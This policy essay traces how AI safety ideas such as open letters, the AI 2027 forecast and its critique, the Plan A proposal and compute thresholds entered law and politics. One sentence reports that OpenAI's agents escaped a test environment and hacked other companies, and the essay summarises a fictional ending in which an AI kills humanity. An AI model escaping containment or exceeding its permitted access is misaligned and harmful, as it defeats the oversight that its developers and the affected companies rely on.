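Reporters used the prize to introduce the idea. CNN called Hinton "a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist". Shibu (2025), *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming With ‘Maternal Instincts’*, lists his Nobel Prize as the first key takeaway and the proposal as the third. EconoTimes put "2024 Nobel Laureate" before his name in its headline.

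The prize probably helped, though nobody can say how much. Hinton already had a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the nickname "godfather of AI", and his warnings made news around the world in 2023, before he won the Nobel. The metaphor was also easy to remember. The Nobel added a credential that readers outside computing recognise, but the committee honoured his work on how networks learn and did not assess his ideas about making them safe.

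### How open letters turn reputation into attention

An open letter combines many reputations in one news story. The organisers write a short text, recruit a few well-known people to sign it first, and publish their names with job titles and prizes. This gives reporters a headline and encourages others to sign. Each extra demand gives somebody a reason to refuse, so organisers who want a long list of names tend to leave out the details that reviewers could test.

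The letter of March 2023 was relatively specific. The Future of Life Institute asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the developers would not. It also asked that the pause be verifiable, but did not explain how anyone would verify it. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, but no pause followed.

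Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* called for reducing that risk to be a priority, but not for a pause. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement explains that it was kept brief to make severe risks easier to discuss, and by that standard it succeeded. Von der Leyen read its single sentence to the European Parliament in September 2023 and attributed it to hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts. This is clear policy influence, because both the wording and the source are traceable. But the statement proposed no remedy, so she added her own, which the signatories had not endorsed by signing. Her proposals included a global panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

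In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and strong public support for doing so. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, along with Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The statement did not specify who would judge whether the two conditions had been met, or how inspectors would recognise a forbidden project.

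### The letters of 2026

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates urged governments to prepare for an economic transformation that could exceed the Industrial Revolution, according to CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026). In "Pacing the Frontier", a letter released two weeks later, 1,224 people working at leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

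The letter's timing helped. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

The letter's wording was a compromise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praises the organisers for saying about as much as they could without losing important signatories. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, complains in the same post that the result was too soft. He thinks "emerging risks" lets readers imagine today's security problems when some signatories mean the end of humanity. Both can be right, because a phrase that two groups understand differently can attract signatures from both. Soares's complaint matters more for policy, because today's security problems and human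 extinction call for different policies.

Unlike the earlier letters, this one presented the lack of a method as the problem to solve. Officials can accept a request for research without believing that any particular tool works. Some legislators soon went further. In a statement of 3 September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws used the phrase "pace the frontier" and called on companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. Five weeks earlier, in July, the engineers had said that the world lacked the tools for this. The summer's hacking incidents may also have influenced the lawmakers, but their use of the letter's phrase suggests that the letter had some influence.

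In October Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists made a more concrete request. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked for a global organisation to write rules for containing AI models capable of hacking and to keep a list of containment failures. The second task is modest, and a public record of failures would be useful even to people who disagree about extinction.

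*The MisAnthropic Statement* was published on 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Rather than make a proposal, it accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks work at the Center for AI Safety, which they say led the effort, but the centre's own press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says only that it "joined" the coalition.

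The short text offers no evidence, but the AI Safety Index supports the charge about weakened pledges, both for Anthropic and for three of its competitors. News coverage focused on who had signed, and a headline for Constantin (2026), *‘Not a safe AI company’*, led with "Nobel and Turing winners". One of the Nobel laureates, Sheldon Glashow, won his prize for particle physics. Another, Oliver Hart, studies contracts and the ownership of firms, which is closer to the question of whether a company will keep its promises. The signatories also included Soares, who wants AI development halted, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants it to go faster, so they would probably reject each other's remedies even though they agreed about Anthropic.

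| Letter | Request | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training the most powerful systems for six months | A limit and a duration, but no means of verification |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | None |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Ban superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | Conditions for lifting the ban, but nobody to judge them |
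| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Develop tools for pacing AI development | None yet, because the request is to develop one |
| Containment letter, October 2026 | Create an international standards body | An institution with two tasks |
| MisAnthropic Statement, November 2026 | Reject Anthropic's pursuit of power | None |

A list of signatures is also a poor measure of opinion, because it leaves out everyone who declined to sign and everyone who never saw the letter. Mowshowitz reproduces a count from the day of the July letter, when 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The other employees may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or been away.

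### How far an expert's authority extends

Officials have good reasons to listen to people who build AI. Company employees see systems months before the public does. When more than a thousand of them say that progress may soon outrun their ability to control it, they are reporting on their own work. Hinton also kept working on neural networks for decades while many colleagues thought them a dead end, so his judgement of what they can learn has a strong record.

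Hinton's record is weaker on how AI will be used outside the laboratory. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 hospitals were still short of radiologists, and Hinton conceded that he had spoken too broadly. He knew a great deal about image recognition, but the forecast also depended on what radiologists do all day, who is liable for a missed tumour and how hospitals buy software.

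Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, went much further in September 2026 and said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. That is false, and Huang's company sells the chips that AI runs on. But he also said that Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction was "not grounded on science", and no established method does produce such a number. Hinton replied that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison is a reasonable argument for caution when the odds are uncertain. It is less helpful for choosing a remedy, because a passenger can stay off the bus, while governments have to choose among measures that might fail or do harm.

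Evaluating AI proposals usually requires several kinds of expertise. Machine-learning researchers can judge whether training is likely to make a model care about people. Diplomats and arms-control specialists can judge whether China would honour a pause, and lawyers can judge whether a standards body could compel a company to report its failures. A Nobel laureate in physics may have sensible views on all three questions, as may any well-informed person, but the prize is not evidence that they do.

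Deferring to prizewinners also fails when they disagree. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio have signed warnings of extinction from AI, while LeCun has called such fears preposterous. An official who wants to follow the prizewinners must decide which of them to believe, and the award they share is no help in choosing.

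## AI 2027: a forecast read by the US vice president

Officials may also trust someone on AI because their past predictions were accurate, as some of Daniel Kokotajlo's were. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about where AI was heading. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the writer Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, a reader who missed the date could have mistaken the story for a slightly garbled history of the next four years. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he wrote it. He left in 2024, in a split that the New York Times and others covered, and founded a non-profit, the AI Futures Project, to write a sequel.

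That sequel, *AI 2027*, came out on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo wrote it with Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the forecaster Eli Lifland. It describes month by month how a fictional American company automates its programming in March 2027, uses the resulting AI to speed up its research and soon has superintelligence. In one ending, the AI kills everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres. In the other, the government slows the race and people survive.

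Lifland and his co-authors did not expect events to follow this story exactly. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, he says they wrote what they thought most likely on the big questions and then had to invent details that were each improbable. He recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the AI developing the goals it has in the story.

### Seven weeks from publication to the vice president

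*AI 2027*'s authors reported almost a million visitors to their website within weeks, and gave talks at Harvard University, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. In mid-May the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast. Douthat's interview with the US vice-president, JD Vance, appeared on 21 May, according to Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025). Vance said he had read the paper by Douthat's earlier guest. He didn't give its title, which may be why the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports only that he "appeared to reference" *AI 2027*. Axios' *First look* states that he read it.

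Douthat asked whether the US government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might continue if America stopped. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* argues that the scenario failed to make officials take a pause seriously, because its thriller plot about a race with China drowned out its message about safety.

American officials had treated technology as a contest with China for years, though, so Vance hardly needed *AI 2027* to make him worry about China. He had already put opportunity ahead of safety at the Paris summit in February 2025. His remark to Douthat is therefore weak evidence that the document changed his mind, although it is good evidence that it reached him.

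### How the timelines model works

The story needed a date for the *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any programming task the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, estimated the date with two models. Most of the later argument was about the simpler model, which extends METR's measurements of time horizons.

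METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing the same tasks. If a model completes half of the tasks that take people an hour, its time horizon is one hour. In early 2025 METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and considerably faster in the most recent year. Lifland and Jurkovic used a stricter threshold of 80%, by which the best model they considered had a time horizon of 15 minutes.

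Their forecast then takes four steps.

1. Choose the time horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of human work, and Lifland chose ten years.
2. Choose how time horizons will grow. The forecasters gave a weight of 45% to *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. They gave about the same weight to steady doubling, and the rest to growth that slows down.
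3. Add a few months for the AI to become fast and cheap.
4. Shorten the result, because better AI should speed up AI research.

A computer repeats the calculation many times with different values from the forecasters' ranges, which produces a spread of dates.

In the superexponential version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes D months, the second takes 0.9D, the third 0.81D, and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is finite:

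D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = D ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10D

The forecasters' central estimate of D was 4.5 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite 45 months after April 2025, in January 2029. If the doubling time stayed constant, the horizon would double only ten times by then. The table applies both kinds of growth to the two forecasters' thresholds, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year and leaving out steps 3 and 4.

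| Time horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady growth | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | Unlimited | Never | 45 months |

Lifland's threshold is about 80 times higher than Jurkovic's, but the superexponential curve reaches it less than eight months later. The choice of curve therefore matters much more than the definition of a superhuman coder.

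The result is also sensitive to D and to the 10% reduction. The forecasters thought D could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 9 months, which puts the infinite horizon between 25 and 90 months away. If each doubling took 15% less time instead of 10%, the central estimate would fall from 45 months to 30. The original model allowed for uncertainty about D but fixed the reduction at 10%.

### titotal's critique and the authors' replies

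Hundreds of people, including Yoshua Bengio, had commented on *AI 2027* before publication, but errors remained in the code of the timelines model. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), a detailed public check, appeared on 19 June 2025, four weeks after Vance's interview. It went through roughly 300 lines of code and redrew the curves. The pseudonymous writer is a computational physicist who claims no expertise in AI, but checking numerical models is ordinary work for a physicist, so the critique counts as technical scrutiny of the timelines forecast. It did not cover the rest of the scenario, such as its politics or its account of how an AI might turn against people.

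titotal's main complaint was that the authors had barely justified the superexponential curve. One of their arguments was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this would make recent progress look faster than it really was, which weakens the case for the curve. The authors withdrew the argument. They had also suggested that moving from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be half as hard as moving from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. titotal doubted this, partly because AI models learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects. The recent speed-up in METR's data could equally have been a one-off gain or the start of a faster but steady trend.

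The authors published a full reply in late 2025. They admitted that their thinking about the curve had been underdeveloped, but said they had since become more confident in it. METR measures a task by how long people take to do it, so an AI that could do everything people can do, however long the task, would have an infinite time horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is coming, growth in time horizons must speed up at some point.

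This is a reasonable argument for faster growth eventually, but it doesn't support a figure of 10% or a start in 2025. Lifland's intuition was that the effect would become substantial only at horizons of weeks or months. He conceded that the formula was probably too aggressive at shorter horizons, although the model applied it from 15 minutes onwards.

titotal also noticed that the date of the infinite horizon depends only on D and the 10%. An AI that started with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach infinity on the same day as one that started with 15 minutes. The authors answered that a much weaker AI would be further back on the curve, where doublings take longer, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also raise D. That deals with the nanosecond example. It also confirms how much the forecast depends on two numbers, one of which the authors had chosen largely by intuition.

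In another test, titotal ran the model backwards and found that it implied AI research was going about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had put AI's contribution at between 3% and 30%. The cause was a bug. In the model, researchers with AI worked at 1.1 times their normal speed in early 2025 and would work at 8.5 times that speed once they had a superhuman coder. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is about 3.1. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, and add it to the normal speed of 1, which gives about 1.9.

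Fixing this bug moved the model's median date back by nine months. It also made the superexponential curve fit METR's past data much better, but the authors admitted this was partly luck, because they had not tested the fit before publishing.

The forecasters also apologised for a graph. It appeared on the *AI 2027* website and on social media, where Kokotajlo said that new data seemed consistent with it and Alexander called it AI 2027's prediction. titotal discovered that the timelines model had not produced the curve. The caption also gave the reduction per doubling as 15% instead of 10%, and the forecasters later found a coding error in the curve. They correctly pointed out that the mistake had hurt their own case, since the graph showed faster growth in 2025 than the model's typical path and so made real progress look slow. But readers who compared new results with the graph were still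 not testing the model.

Finally, titotal drew six curves that could arguably fit METR's 11 data points, depending on which points a forecaster had reasons to ignore. The predicted arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from within a year to never. The AI 2027 authors agreed with this section and said it would have suited their own blog.

The two sides still disagree about what to do when the data allow so many answers. titotal thinks that weak models give guesses a false authority, and recommends plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters reply that people have to guess anyway, and that a rough model is better than intuition alone. Someone who starts law school, for example, is betting that AI will not replace lawyers too soon. They compare *AI 2027* to military war games about Taiwan. This is a fair defence of writing scenarios, but an official who sees one date and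 one rising curve will probably not think of the other five.

The AI 2027 team paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. The corrections, along with a few changes by the team, moved the median date for a superhuman coder in Lifland's version of the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. titotal did the work in spare time using public code, so a government adviser could have commissioned the same check before the vice president read the paper.

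### The new date and the reaction to it

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his estimate was now around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent AI sceptic, had called the scenario a work of fiction from the start. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he treated Kokotajlo's post as an admission of failure and argued that the United States had built its national policy around a fantasy. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry and felt misled.

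Krishnan had some reason to complain. The year in the title was the one the authors thought most likely (the mode), but their medians, the dates by which they thought the chance reached 50%, were later. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never, the mode is 2027 but the median is 2029. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By AGI they meant AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual work.

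AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) concedes that the authors had not displayed their medians very prominently. It also complains that newspapers exaggerated the delay by comparing the old mode with new medians. The Irish Examiner, for instance, reported that the date for fully autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s. The authors' AGI medians changed by less, but the shift was still large for a nine-month period. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035.

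These later dates drew on a new model the project had released on 31 December 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an *automated coder*, a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median for AGI was November 2028, according to figures readers quoted in comments to the AI Futures Project.

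Marcus's claims need the same checks. He does not name a policy that would have been different without *AI 2027*. He also states flatly that AGI will not arrive during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. His post gives no calculation to support this forecast.

### How the predictions have fared

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions for people to grade. A forum post from autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027*, judged that progress was only about a month behind the story. But in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, although most of their descriptions of events were on schedule.

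| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | Best score was 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached that value by October |

Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose respondents expected a score of 88% on the same programming test by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81%, and AI companies' combined revenue was about twice what the respondents had expected.

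The 65% depends on how the authors combined their results. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. A simple average of the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors were also grading themselves against estimates they had since revised. One of them explained on the blog Second Thoughts that AI's effect on research speed scored only 17% mostly because they had changed their minds about how large that effect was at the start.

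*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the overall estimate to roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. It also recorded some clearly wrong predictions. In the story, China's government merges its AI projects by mid-2026 and gives them most of the country's new computing power, but nothing like that seems to have happened. Surveys also showed that public concern about AI had grown much less than the authors had expected.

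The strongest recent evidence on speed is METR's November 2026 report that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, nearly twice as fast as the long-run trend it had found in early 2025. Anyone who expected a return to seven-month doublings was wrong. But this rate does not settle whether the curve is superexponential or steady, because it falls between the two predictions. With the forecasters' central numbers and no research speed-ups, the superexponential curve should by then have been doubling about every 2.5 months, and the steady one every 4.5. Of titotal's six curves, the closest match is probably "new normal", a fast but steady trend that reaches Jurkovic's threshold in mid-2027 and Lifland's in mid-2029.

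The level AI has reached supports *AI 2027* less well than the speed of its progress does. A typical path from the original model, chosen to match the story's date of March 2027, puts the 80% time horizon at about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on the easier standard of 50% success. The true gap may be smaller, because METR's newer tasks are harder and companies have stronger unreleased models. A superhuman coder in 2027 remains possible, so it is too early to say whether *AI 2027* or its critics were right about it.

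The forecasters themselves now rely less on time horizons. Lifland and colleagues think it is unclear which horizon, if any, would correspond to an automated coder, and prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's central estimates are that AI makes programmers at leading companies twice as fast, that the added speed doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to working 20 times as fast. The added speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026.

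This method is simpler and depends much less on the shape of the curve, but its starting figure is hard to measure. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them about four times as fast. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An official who asks for the authors' latest date therefore gets a number that still depends heavily on judgement.

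### Plan A

A government with a perfect forecast would still have to decide what to do. *AI 2027* includes an ending in which people survive, but does not recommend it as a policy. On 9 July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland, Dean, Ryan Greenblatt and Brendan Halstead published a policy recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until about 2040.

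Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how the agreement would work. Alexander, who wrote the post, also contributed some of the plan's text.

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity that large data centres use. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of them.
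3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side can inspect what the other is doing. The monitoring equipment would need another year or two of development.
4. They let companies train stronger models under a shared limit, which both countries raise at the same rate.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts, keep it in secure data centres and use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

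The authors also explain why the delay should not last much longer. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse, and better chips and methods will eventually let small groups train dangerous models on hardware that is easy to hide. A government could also cheat by secretly using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors had missed. The authors calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to build an AI that gave the government a decisive advantage.

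The most obvious objection is political. Axios points to a gridlocked Congress, tensions with China and an administration that had only recently come to support AI safety. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still worth recommending what would be good, even if the audience probably would not listen. Alexander expects people who want faster AI progress to object to any slowdown. He answers that the plan would still bring enormous economic growth, with yearly payments to each citizen rising from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. These figures make the plan look less credible, and they are not needed to argue for inspecting chips.

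A more serious problem is that the plan assumes America makes only good decisions, while requiring other countries to behave realistically, including by cheating. Scenario scrutiny tests a proposal by imagining a future in which somebody tries it, and the plan applies this test to other countries but not to the United States. A future president who wanted to hide chips or abandon the agreement could ruin the plan just as easily as a Chinese leader could.

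Plan A is easier to check than a predicted date for superintelligence, because specialists can examine its parts separately. Engineers can try to defeat the monitoring equipment, and auditors can test whether they can trace the chips through sales records. The 98.5% estimate deserves particular attention because if inspectors found only 95%, the hidden share would be more than three times as large, and a secret project might succeed well before 2040.

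Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, less than 12 weeks after Plan A came out, according to the AI Futures Project. The day after the plan's release, Larsen had written that a lot of work on it remained. Senators interested in the plan could ask for an independent check of the chip estimate before they support a treaty that depends on that estimate.

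## How compute thresholds and company safety frameworks became law

Plan A is only a recommendation, but lawmakers have already adopted two other AI safety proposals. One is the compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to an AI model. The other is the safety framework, the kind of policy that sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish. Both were tentative ideas in 2023 and were part of European and American rules by the end of 2025.

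### Why lawmakers chose training computation

A legislature that wants to regulate only the most dangerous AI models has to specify which ones they are, but nobody can measure danger directly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training computation is the best available substitute. Developers can calculate it easily and estimate it before training starts, and the companies that rent out chips can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Because computation is expensive, a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Developers also cannot easily avoid the rule by using less computation, because with the same methods a smaller training run generally produces a weaker model.

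Computation is less closely connected with risk. More computation usually makes a model better at predicting text, better prediction usually brings new abilities, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. Because each of these links is imperfect, Heim and Koessler call computation a "very crude proxy for risk".

For a standard language model, engineers estimate training computation with a short formula:

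C = 6ND

C is the total number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

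Two of the Llama models Meta released in 2024 fall on opposite sides of the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) | 3.8 × 10^25 |

Training the smaller model took 63% of the compute set as the EU's threshold, and training the larger one took nearly four times the threshold. Neither reached 10^26 operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and now in California's law. The smaller model would have exceeded the EU threshold, with no added parameters, if Meta had trained it on 24 trillion tokens.

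The formula is less reliable for models that use only some of their parameters on each token. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, also describes a method based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time. Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, used this method in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* to estimate the cost of reaching each threshold. Clark assumed Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of full speed for $2 an hour, and added 50% for mistakes. Reaching 10^25 operations would then cost about $10 million, and reaching 10^26 about $104 million.

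The thresholds measure total operations, but people often mistake them for speeds. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* describes the American figure as 10^26 operations *per second*, a speed that would require about 125 billion of the chips in Clark's example.

### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

The figure 10^26 appears in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a preprint that researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies first posted in July 2023. The 7 November version, dated eight days after Biden's order, gives the number only as an example and says it has no "definite recommendation". A footnote estimates that a training run of that size would cost nearly $100 million or more. The preprint also says that nobody had a rigorous way to tell in advance whether a planned model would be dangerous.

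Biden's order required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected it from theft and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

European negotiators considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 operations, a 100,000-fold range, and settled on 10^25 in December 2023. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* says that the idea of counting operations entered the talks late, and connects it to the July preprint. The article says it is unclear how the EU's lower figure relates to the preprint's "sufficiently dangerous capabilities".

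People who commented at the time on the threshold of 10^25 operations mostly discussed which models and companies it would cover. Hacker (2023), a law professor, thought it was too high because only GPT-4 and perhaps two or three other models exceeded it. Three months later, Clark predicted that it would cover more companies than regulators expected. Neither argued that a model becomes dangerous at 10^25 operations.

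In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) found no justification for either figure in the policies that use them. Heim and Koessler supplied a rationale afterwards. In mid-2024 the European threshold covered the most advanced existing models, while the American one covered only the next generation. That is a sensible way to choose a level, but the level soon becomes outdated. The computation used to train the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year, or tenfold every 20 months.

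California's lawmakers came closest to giving evidence for their threshold. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. According to ABC News, Wiener told critics at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that this excluded models which tests had already shown to be unable to cause critical harm. His argument supports exempting models below the threshold, but it doesn't show how far above it models become dangerous.

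Ben Horowitz, one of the firm's founders, asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model of that size. The bill would have allowed such a model but required its developer to test it and take precautions. Horowitz needed to show that these requirements would stop the research, and his question is not evidence that they would.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. One of his objections was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which also defines a frontier model by 10^26 operations. President Trump had already revoked Biden's order, the first rule to use that threshold, in January 2025.

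### Hooker's critique and the case for a first filter

Hooker led the research division of the AI company Cohere and was one of many co-authors of *Frontier AI Regulation*. She mainly objects that computation predicts a model's abilities less and less well, because developers keep finding better data and training methods. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 easily outperformed the older, 180-billion-parameter Falcon.

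Falcon has 22 times as many parameters as the small Llama, but by the 6ND formula it used only about five times as much computation, because Llama's developers trained their model on far more text. A regulator who ranked the two by computation would still have put Falcon, the weaker model, first.

Hooker adds that some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, appear in models far below either threshold. She also thinks the rules on what to count are vague enough for companies to exploit. She recommends a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a set percentage of each year's models, along with an index that combines several measures of risk.

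Heim and Koessler answer that a threshold should be used only to identify models that need closer examination, and that the safeguards for each model should depend on tests of the model itself. EU law already treats online platforms this way. Any platform with at least 45 million monthly users must assess its risks, whether or not it has caused harm. The AI Act also lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and lets the Commission designate a model below it as one that does.

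This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because a developer whose model is wrongly flagged only has to complete an assessment and some paperwork. It works less well for dangerous models that the threshold misses. The Commission can designate a small model only if somebody notices it, and the threshold was meant to save officials from looking at every model.

Heim and Koessler also expected the connection between computation and ability to change gradually. They doubted that improvements made after the main training run would let a model skip several generations. In September 2024, a few months after their paper, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by spending more computation on reasoning during use. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this extra computation could make a model below a training threshold as powerful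 as one above it. A rule that counted computation during use would depend on how each customer ran the model, which is much harder to regulate. A model as old as GPT-4, though, might waste most of the extra computation.

By 2025 Heim had revised some of this advice in a study with Erben and colleagues. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only the computation used in the main training run, because later training usually added about 1%. Erben and colleagues say the connection between that run and a model's abilities has weakened, and they recommend counting, by default, all computation that directly changes the parameters of the model a company releases. They also admit that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. Researchers should change their advice when the technology changes, but the EU had set its threshold in law before these experts had settled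 how to count computation.

### Whether to raise or lower the threshold

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 81 will have passed 10^26. Erben and colleagues think a threshold works best when it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. On that forecast, the EU's present threshold of 10^25 would cover at least eight times as many models as they recommend.

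A compute threshold meant to identify the most advanced models has to rise as training runs grow. If the aim is to identify models capable of a particular harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested a formula that would lower the threshold over time. The AI Act compares models with "the most advanced" ones, which favours raising it, even though a model that can help make a weapon remains dangerous after better models appear.

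Governments also have economic reasons for preferring certain thresholds. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision.

Under the law, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission must amend the threshold as technology develops, and it can do so without a new act of Parliament. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* reported, based on an internal note, that a review of the threshold was among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens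 of models were likely to cross the threshold in the following months.

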